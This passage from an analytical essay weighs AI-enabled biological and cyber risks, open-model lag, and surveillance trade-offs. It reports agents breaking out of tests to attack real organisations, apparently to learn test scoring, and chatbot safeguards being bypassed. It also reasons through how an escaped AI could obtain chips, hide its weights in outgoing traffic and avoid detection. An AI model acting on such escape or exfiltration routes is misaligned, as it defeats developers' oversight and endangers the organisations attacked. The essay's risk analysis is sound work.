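| Layer | Against a lone attacker | Against a company or state |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Keeps him from training a powerful model himself | Strong, except for hidden chips |
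| Shared limit on capability | Limits how much help he can get | Strong while the agreement lasts |
| Publishing research methods | Slightly harmful, and more so as training gets cheaper | Strong, because rivals can see dangerous work |
| Unpublished weights and refusals | The main barrier | Weak, because a state can train its own model |
| Hardening, such as air filters and vaccines | Works if it is ready in time | Some protection |
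| Monitored economic zones | Works if he needs advanced equipment | Strong if foreign inspectors have full access |
| AI control of nuclear weapons | None | Strong from about 2040, if the AI is trustworthy |

If a microbiologist in 2035 asked an AI to help him start a plague, it would refuse. But the plan deliberately spreads AI among many companies in many countries, each with its own regulator, and he would need only one company's safeguards to fail. If 20 companies each had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping him, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one would fail. Common standards would reduce this risk, and the published training records would help rivals notice a company that had not trained its AI to refuse such requests.

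He might also use an old model. The ban applies only to new open-weight models, so those released before 2029 would still be in circulation. These would be weaker than the AIs of 2035, but he only needs one good enough to correct his mistakes. This is probably the largest gap in the protection against loners, and it grows with every capable model that companies publish before the agreement begins.

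Strict refusals also harm legitimate users. In the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026), a writer complains that leading chatbots often stop harmless conversations about biology, which will drive "heroes and villains alike" to other tools. Plan A would leave fewer other tools, which would be good protection against the villains but would also leave a researcher looking for a cure without an alternative.

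The zones would help if making a pathogen required the factories and laboratories of the 2030s, but they would do little if an attacker could make it with equipment that universities already own. So a great deal depends on the hardening, which can work whatever equipment the attacker uses. The scenario has an advantage over Buterin's programme here, since an economy that nearly doubles every year could pay for filters and vaccines far more easily than today's. The danger is greatest early on, before the growing economy has produced them.

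The discussion of the LessWrong post shows how much might depend on the hardening. One commenter predicted that terrorists would engineer pandemics if governments dropped the ban on open weights. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought that it might be acceptable. He suggested that the defences of the early 2030s might prevent the worst until a robot economy made people safer still "by rendering the biosphere unnecessary", presumably meaning that people could survive without the natural world. People might be safe in such a future, but if terrorists could ruin the biosphere, it would lose much of what makes the hopeful visions attractive.

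## Whether biological defence can keep up with attack

Kokotajlo thinks a single terrorist with a well-designed pathogen might be impossible to stop, while Buterin expects clean air, quick tests and stronger immune systems to stop even measles. Biological attack probably divides pessimists from optimists more than any other threat, and much of the disagreement is about how quickly people can respond to a spreading pathogen.

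### Why germs favour the attacker

Amodei is pessimistic because germs spread by themselves, while people have to organise the response. Doctors have to notice the infection, scientists have to design a vaccine or drug, and health workers have to get it to millions of people. Unless they do all this extremely fast, much of the damage happens before the vaccine or drug reaches people. He wants AI to help with early warning, air purification, rapid vaccines and better protective equipment, and he can imagine the balance shifting towards defence one day. Until then, he says, "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited", and preventing attacks is the main protection.

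Suppose 100 people are infected, each case infects six others, and each round of infection takes five days. If nothing slows the spread, the ninth round, after 45 days, will infect about a billion people. Rich countries aim to have a vaccine 100 days after scientists sequence a new virus. Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, points out that the Omicron variant of Covid had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe 100 days after scientists sequenced it. He expects a virus released in several airports at once to spread considerably faster.

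Amodei also worries that AI will give the skill to kill to people who want to kill, whereas the people who have that skill now mostly don't. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could already make a virus from published information. If Bostrom is right that about one person in a million would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences, there is about a 3 per cent chance that any of them would. If AI gave 30 million people the same skill, about 30 of them would be willing to use it that way.

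The link was never completely reliable. Seiichi Endo, who started Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, was a trained virologist. Amodei adds that Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that education protects us less than the 3 per cent figure implies.

*Five Things* summarises a Cambridge researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They had used chatbots to plan attacks and design weapons, and had got round the safeguards without much trouble. They did not rule out biological weapons, but the group was probably not pursuing them. This fits the objection that most violent people prefer other methods, but it also shows that chatbots' refusals did not stop a determined group in 2024.

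Attackers may also lack knowledge that is not yet public. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that there was still no credible example of a virus likely to start a new pandemic. He worried that well-meaning researchers would find one and publish it, so he proposed a "pandemic test-ban treaty" against research meant to identify such viruses. He also wanted those responsible for a catastrophe to be liable for it and to carry insurance. These measures would only delay the danger, giving people time to build defences.

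### How much AI helps a beginner

The best evidence on whether AI can give an amateur the skills of a virologist comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence.

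The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it.

So few people finished the core tasks that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

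Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's results are compatible with doubling but not tripling, at least for laboratory work. Computer-based tests give more dramatic results. According to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

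The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes skill that people gain only through practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason in the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks, which showed that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Of the 60 people who got as far as asking for materials, only 29 started the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

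If all 60 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 may have been more careful than the others. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn biosecurity officials against relying on attackers' inexperience.

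Other features of the trial make the danger look larger than it is. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, but a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. The participants also practised separate tasks instead of running a whole project.

The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps people who already know some biology. In 2026, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on written plans, using its Claude Mythos Preview model. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. This suggests that AI may help experts more than beginners, which could make a malicious expert like Endo more dangerous.

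Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on today's biological risk, according to enikos.gr's September 2026 summary of *New York Times* reporting. He and others worry more about AI models trained directly on genetic data. The same summary reports that Anthropic had just blocked several possible attempts to use its models to weaponise pathogens, and that some requests seemed to come from state laboratories. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a policy specialist at the Center for AI Safety expects a sudden alarm about AI and biology within a year, and possibly a real attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that any AI agent had started a bioweapons project on its own.

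The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial had a much worse result, with AI making beginners five times as successful. They evidently believe that outbreaks are now prevented mainly by things other than a lack of skill.

### Checking orders for DNA

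An attacker who knows how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, so defence depends heavily on how well suppliers of made-to-order DNA screen their customers and orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

In November 2026 the United States replaced its voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders with a requirement. Researchers with federal money will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders, according to a report in the journal *Science* relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days. Esvelt welcomes it but notes that it covers only people with federal funding, and Endy doubts that the agency in charge has enough money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone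 else?* urges Congress to extend screening to all other buyers. Other countries could follow without a treaty, because foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers, as Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second target refers to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would fail about 72 per cent of the time. In the MIT study the figure was about 5 per cent.

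Stopping 72 per cent of orders would cut successful ones by a factor of about 3.6, while Esvelt thinks secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. The last few lax suppliers matter a great deal because an attacker would look for them, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep their identities secret.

Screening also needs maintenance. In 2025 researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the companies had fixed the flaw before the researchers published. Nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The case is encouraging because defenders found the flaw first, but the search for such flaws needs continued funding.

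### How much transmission people have to block

People can end an outbreak without blocking every infection. If each case would infect six others, the outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than five of those six infections, or 83 per cent. In general, they have to block a share greater than 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people each case would infect. Several mediocre measures can achieve this together. For example, three measures that each halve transmission would reduce six new infections per case to 0.75.

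| People each case infects | Share of transmission to block | Measures needed if each one halves transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 67 per cent | 2 |
| 6 | more than 83 per cent | 3 |
| 12 | more than 92 per cent | 4 |
| 18 | more than 94 per cent | 5 |

This works only if the measures fail for different people. Masks, tests and staying at home all depend on cooperation, and people who refuse one will often refuse the others. If a third of the population ignored all advice and mixed freely with everyone else, each infected person in that group would pass the disease to two others in it, and the outbreak would keep growing among them however careful everybody else was. It would stop only if fewer than one person in six refused.

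Getting below the threshold would greatly limit the harm from an attack. At 0.75 new infections per case, an attacker who infected 1,000 people would cause about 4,000 infections in total. Some victims would still die, but civilisation could survive many such attacks, and the police would no longer have to stop nearly every attempt.

### What each defence can do

Early detection gives the other defences more time. In the example above, every five days of earlier warning means a sixth as many new cases when people start to respond. Esvelt recommends sequencing all the genetic material in samples without looking for any particular germ, because anything that spreads exponentially will eventually show up as a growing signal. SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, already does this with wastewater. According to *Five Things*, SecureBio has analysed more than a trillion fragments of genetic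 sequence and can now tell harmless traces of biotechnology, such as those left by vaccine factories, from signs of an engineered pathogen.

Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it take months. Esvelt also thinks a capable attacker could make a virus that resists known vaccines and drugs, and notes that there is still no vaccine against HIV. He supports faster vaccine production but wants plans that would work without it.

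Esvelt would give protective equipment first to the people who keep food, water, power, policing and health care running, about 10 per cent of Americans. Each would need a comfortable battery-powered mask that supplies filtered air. In his rough estimate, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses, and a good existing mask would let through between one and six. He would add germ-killing lights inside the mask to deal with those. Equipping a tenth of the population would hardly slow an epidemic, since six infections per case would fall only to about 5.4, but it might prevent basic services from collapsing.

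Ventilation, filters and germ-killing lamps protect people without requiring them to do anything. The most promising lamps use far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres, which damages germs but hardly penetrates the outer layer of the skin or eye. According to the studies Esvelt cites, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre inactivates about 90 per cent of the germs in the air or on a surface. In 2022 an American guideline allowed a daily skin dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre. Spread over eight hours, that would inactivate 90 per cent of germs every one to two minutes. Under a stricter international guideline, which allowed 23 millijoules, the same reduction would take 20 to 40 minutes.

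Even the higher limit may not protect two people talking face to face, because germs can cross the gap in about a second. Esvelt thinks stopping a disease as contagious as measles would require around 1 millijoule per second, 60 times the American limit averaged over a working day. He hopes further studies will show this to be safe, or that lamps could be turned up to that level only while people are speaking. As of 2022, nobody had measured how much the lamps reduced the spread of disease among people.

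Cost is the other obstacle. In 2022, lamps for 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year. Esvelt puts American losses from common infections at about $2,000 per worker a year, or $20,000 for ten workers in that space. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of those losses to pay for themselves. At a tenth of the price, many employers would have a reason to install them even if they weren't worried about terrorism.

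As a rough example, suppose lamps and filters cover the places where 60 per cent of infections happen and block 90 per cent of transmission there. Each case would then infect about 2.8 people instead of six. Buterin guesses that quick tests could cut transmission to a third, which would lower the figure to 0.92, just below the one infection per case that sustains an epidemic. If the lamps and filters covered only half of infections, or many people ignored their test results, the epidemic would grow.

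Amodei's argument is strongest against defences that people have to organise after an attack, and weaker against lamps and filters that are already running. But no country has yet installed them on anything like this scale, and they would do little against diseases spread through sex, food or mosquitoes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* cites a warning from the research organisation RAND that no single safeguard is enough. It also reports that Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money to speed up vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone make a weapon.

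### Mirror life

A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Enzymes recognise other molecules by their shape, so they might be unable to break down such an organism, and in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. Nobody has yet made one, and Amodei stresses that scientists are uncertain both about how soon anyone could and about what would happen.

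Mirror bacteria would get past many of the defences against ordinary germs. Most vaccines and antibiotics would probably need redesigning, and the enzymes that laboratories use to read DNA would presumably not work on the mirror form. Filters should still work and ultraviolet light should still damage mirror DNA, but both protect people only indoors. A mirror bacterium might multiply in soil and water without infecting anyone, so blocking 83 per cent of transmission between people would not stop it. Filters could not protect forests and farmland either.

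Mirror bacteria are the hardest case for Tabarrok's assumption that every dangerous invention has an antidote. A superintelligence might find one, perhaps a substance that harms only mirror organisms, but people would still have to spread it everywhere the bacteria had gone.

Prevention looks more promising, because hardly anyone needs a living mirror organism. The medical benefits come from single mirror molecules, which last longer in the body, and chemists can make those without creating anything alive. *Singapore Establishes Framework to Block Synthetic Mirror Life Creation*, from Pravda.ru, which is not a strong source, reports that Singapore's public funders will refuse to pay for the creation of mirror life but will still allow work on mirror molecules. Such a rule does little harm to medicine. It would give much less protection if, as Amodei fears, a sufficiently powerful AI could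 work out how to make a mirror organism much sooner than people could alone and help someone outside the funded laboratories make one.

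## Whether cyberattack and rogue or stolen AI can be contained

Nobody can recall an AI model after its developer publishes it, just as nobody could recall mirror bacteria after a release. But computers are easier to protect than forests, because a fix to a popular program can reach hundreds of millions of machines over the internet. The fix has to arrive before the attack, so most optimistic visions assume that the careful side has better AI than everyone else and keeps its lead. Researchers have begun to measure how long such a lead lasts.

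### How quickly others catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Open-weight models probably lag a little further behind closed ones in hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag for October, with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's combined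 hacking tests.

Individual comparisons vary more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's abilities had prompted international warnings four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic ran the test and has a commercial reason to warn about open models, although this warning meant admitting that a competitor had nearly caught up.

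How much a lead of a few months helps defenders depends on how fast AI's hacking ability is rising. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking task AI can handle, measured by how long a human expert would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also finds that open models are about 5.7 months behind, so the best closed model could handle tasks twice as long as the best open one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a slower doubling time of about eight months. At that pace, a model with a four-month lead could handle tasks only 1.4 times as long. On either estimate, defenders have a modest lead, while the abilities available to everyone else keep growing.

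A company's refusals will therefore probably keep a harmful ability from attackers for only about half a year, until an open model has it too. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models.

### What the best systems can break into

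One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, this suggests that the gains weren't limited to one company.

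AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two had (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

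In some respects, the result is less alarming than it sounds. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no security team, human or AI, was watching the network, and that a set-up mistake let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. The goal was also narrow. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

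OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match it between January and April 2027, and anyone with a copy will be able to remove its safeguards. AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps, but four to seven months is still a short time to improve the security of every hospital and water company.

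### Whether the repairs arrive in time

The same abilities also help defenders, and the web browser Firefox is the best-documented example. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in Firefox in February 2026, more than people reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated 14 of them highly severe. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

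The claim depends on the program running out of flaws, as the one with 100 flaws does at the bottom of the table. Nobody knows whether Firefox is close to running out of flaws. A reader commenting on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, asked how long a project would have to do nothing but fix flaws before AI stopped finding them so quickly.

An experiment that autumn suggests that Firefox is still vulnerable. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive it, which gives attackers time to exploit the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each new version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's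 computer. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computation, although the researchers spent over $100,000 in all, including on their test environment. Similar spending on Chrome produced no working attacks.

The experiment also helped Mozilla. The attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open models favour either attackers or defenders overall. But their result matters for any future that relies on a lead, because each repair the leader publishes gives away part of that lead until users install it.

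The number of computers left vulnerable depends heavily on how quickly owners install repairs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that ten million computers share a flaw, that defenders release a repair at the start of a four-month lead over attackers, and that half of the remaining owners install it each month. When the attackers catch up, 625,000 computers are still vulnerable. A seven-month lead would leave about 78,000. If half of the remaining owners installed the repair each week instead, even the four-month lead would leave fewer than 100. Automatic updates therefore do more good than extending the lead in AI by a few months.

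Browsers are among the fastest software to update, with Firefox and Chrome now updating every week. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it, to protect people who are slow to update. Open models lag behind the leading ones by about as long. Hospitals update more slowly. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft released an update that would have stopped it.

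The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they can't keep them up to date. This is good advice, but a hospital may have no replacement for an old scanner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes the head of Hugging Face, who argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The first argument is right about well-staffed technology companies, which can use AI on the day it arrives, and the second is right about hospitals. An optimistic vision in which everyone is safe has to explain who will put new AI to work defending the hospital.

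### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 AI agents also attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The largest known case was the break-in at Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

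At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software made by one model ran on 15 systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions another incident in AISI's own testing and a press report of one involving a Meta model.

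To study this behaviour safely, AISI ran similar tests in which another AI model simulated the outside world. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The Next Web reported that it did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off the separate programs that normally block such attacks, so Astra's rate measures what the model attempts and overstates what would happen in ordinary use.

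These incidents show that escape from a test environment is a practical problem. The agents could do harm without malice, by pursuing an ordinary goal too far, and their developers were slow to notice. But people had given the agents hacking tools and told them to attack something, which made an attack on the wrong target much more likely than it would be in office work.

None of these models is reported to have copied itself onto outside computers and kept running there against its developer's wishes. The agents reached outside systems but still depended on their developers' computers, so the developers could stop them by ending the test. To survive being shut down, an AI would need computing power that its developer doesn't control.

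### What an escaped AI would need

The supply would have to include computing power. Companies don't usually publish the size of their leading models, but if an escaped model had a trillion parameters and stored each in one byte, a single copy would need 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. They would cost about $400,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give. Their draft treaty would not require the owner to declare so few chips.

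Renting chips would be cheaper at first. At $2 an hour each, 13 chips would cost about $230,000 a year and could run many conversations at once. An AI able to do skilled work online could plausibly earn that much, and one able to hack could steal the money. The AI would have trouble opening a bank account or passing an identity check, so it would probably need stolen identities or human helpers, some of whom might not know what it was.

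Staying hidden may be the hardest part for an escaped AI. A company that rents out chips can see the traffic and check who is paying, and the owner of hijacked chips will eventually investigate why they are so slow. Hiding on home computers avoids these problems, but only a small model would fit on one, and spreading a large model across many over ordinary internet connections would make it very slow. The size limit matters less each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading systems from a year earlier or less. An escaped AI might therefore survive on a gaming computer if it could replace itself with a smaller model as capable as last year's best, though it isn't clear that it would regard the replacement as itself.

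Like an epidemic, the AI would spread only if each copy set up more than one other, on average, before being removed. Suppose a copy needs 20 days, an invented figure, to set up another elsewhere. If defenders find and remove each copy after a week on average, roughly the time OpenAI took to recognise its agents' attack, each copy sets up 0.35 others and the AI dies out. If they need three months, about the time between Anthropic's earliest incident and its disclosure, each sets up 4.5 and the AI spreads. The example suggests that quick detection matters more than a perfect barrier.

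Owning most of the hardware gives the defenders a large advantage. If governments located 98.5 per cent of AI chips, as *AI 2040* estimates they could, an escaped AI that gathered all the others would still face 66 times as many. The defenders could use their chips to search for it, fix the flaws it exploits, and train better models. The escaped AI would fall behind because it couldn't practically train a large model on scattered chips. At the pace AISI estimates, the length of hacking tasks the defenders' best AI could handle would double in eight months.

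The defenders' advantage in hardware may not be enough in two cases. First, an escaped AI may not need to match their computing power. A single copy running on 13 chips would be dangerous if it could persuade somebody to make a plague, and the protection against it would be the same filters, vaccines and DNA screening that protect against human attackers. Second, a hostile AI might have no reason to escape. If it ran inside a leading company and people trusted it, the company's own data centres would be its best hiding place, and it would have the hardware advantage itself. Guardian AIs that police other AIs are supposed to prevent this, but they can do so only if they are trustworthy themselves.

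### Theft, publication and escape

A state can steal a powerful AI model, its developer can publish it, or the model can copy itself to outside computers. All three put a working copy outside the developer's control, but they leave defenders in quite different positions.

| | Theft by a state | Publication | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | One government, at first | Anyone with enough hardware | The AI itself, perhaps with helpers |
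| Hardware | Its own data centres | Whatever people can rent or buy | Whatever the AI can rent or steal |
| Warning for defenders | Possibly none | A known release date | Days to months late |
| Lead over the holders | None on the day of the theft | About four to seven months | None on the day of the escape |
| Undoing it | Practically impossible | Impossible | Possible if defenders find every copy |

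People acting alone benefit most when a model is published. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it from terrorists, who might use it against that government too. But the model could still spread if someone stole it from that government or an official sold it. Theft also immediately removes the leader's advantage, so it matters most in a contest between great powers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states by tracking chips, guarding model weights as governments guard other secrets, and making AI services refuse malicious requests. They compare AI chips to uranium, which works quite well for terrorists and escaped AIs, since these have no chips of their own, but badly for a thief who already owns large data centres. Against such a thief they rely on deterrence, with each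 great power threatening to sabotage any rival project that came close to dominating the world. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat would do nothing to contain a model that anyone can download, and little to contain an AI whose location is unknown.

Guarding a model's weights protects against both theft and escape, because both require moving a large file out of the building. Sending a trillion bytes over a connection that carries only 1,000 bytes a second would take about 32 years, which is how slow connections could protect the research centres in *AI 2040*. A company that serves the public needs a faster connection. If 100 million customers each receive 10,000 bytes of text a day, the company sends out a trillion bytes daily, and a model that hid its weights in 1 per cent of that traffic could get them all out in 100 days. The company would have to inspect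 what it sends or divide the work so that no single system could reach both the weights and the customers, though neither precaution would stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Publication is the only one of the three whose timing people can choose in advance. When Z.ai found how well GLM-5.3 could hack, it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the example of the ten million computers, about 29 per cent of owners would install a repair within two weeks, and 94 per cent within four months. A longer delay would therefore make people much safer with little downside, provided that defenders used the time. It would also have to bind Z.ai's competitors, because its benefit would end once any of them published a comparable model.

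## Whether the protector becomes the greater danger

A government that can make AI companies hold back a dangerous model can also keep the best models for itself. Inspectors, cameras and AI guardians all give whoever controls them power over everyone else, and that power may be abused by those who hold it or taken by someone who will abuse it.

Bostrom describes these dangers himself in the paper that describes the panopticon. Besides helping despots survive, surveillance could let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone, because unusual people could no longer hide. People who thought everything they said was on record might say only what was safe. Even a system that was not abused might lead other governments to build copies without its safeguards. In a footnote, Bostrom considers whether a ruler with AI police and robot workers might kill much of his own population, since he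 would no longer need their labour or fear their revolt. Bostrom thinks the same technology would probably weaken the motive for killing them, because the ruler would be secure anyway and could cheaply give everyone a good standard of living.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that protection could turn out worse than the danger. He points out that the Soviet Union and Maoist China were very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and both men ruled until they died. Their systems softened because later leaders, such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping, were unwilling to let the harm continue. Caplan thinks high officials lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut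 out the world, as North Korea did, but it would then fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it.

For this reason, Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer. Cameras catch dissidents, but the later Soviet leaders could already keep the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Cameras don't catch a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify such people, drugs that would keep a dictator alive, and a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison.

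AI may weaken his point about surveillance. A program that read every official's messages for years might find the secret sceptic without a brain scan. An AI guardian that let nobody change its goals, like Consensus-1, would not need a successor. Amodei's essay suggests that AI could double the human lifespan, which would presumably let dictators live longer too.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He offers these guesses to make the argument clearer. If lasting tyranny and a devastating attack were equally bad, a single world government would have to cut the risk of devastation by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. Someone who accepts the vulnerable world hypothesis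 could easily believe that it would.

Caplan accepts in his chapter that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he evidently doesn't think it is. In a 2008 blog post for Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that the others might be no more dangerous to his readers than air travel. He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism either. He also thinks history shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. In the twentieth century, countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved. That is a good lesson about poverty, because governments have time to see which policy works, but they would not have that time with a germ that could infect a billion people in 45 days.

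### Seizing power with AI

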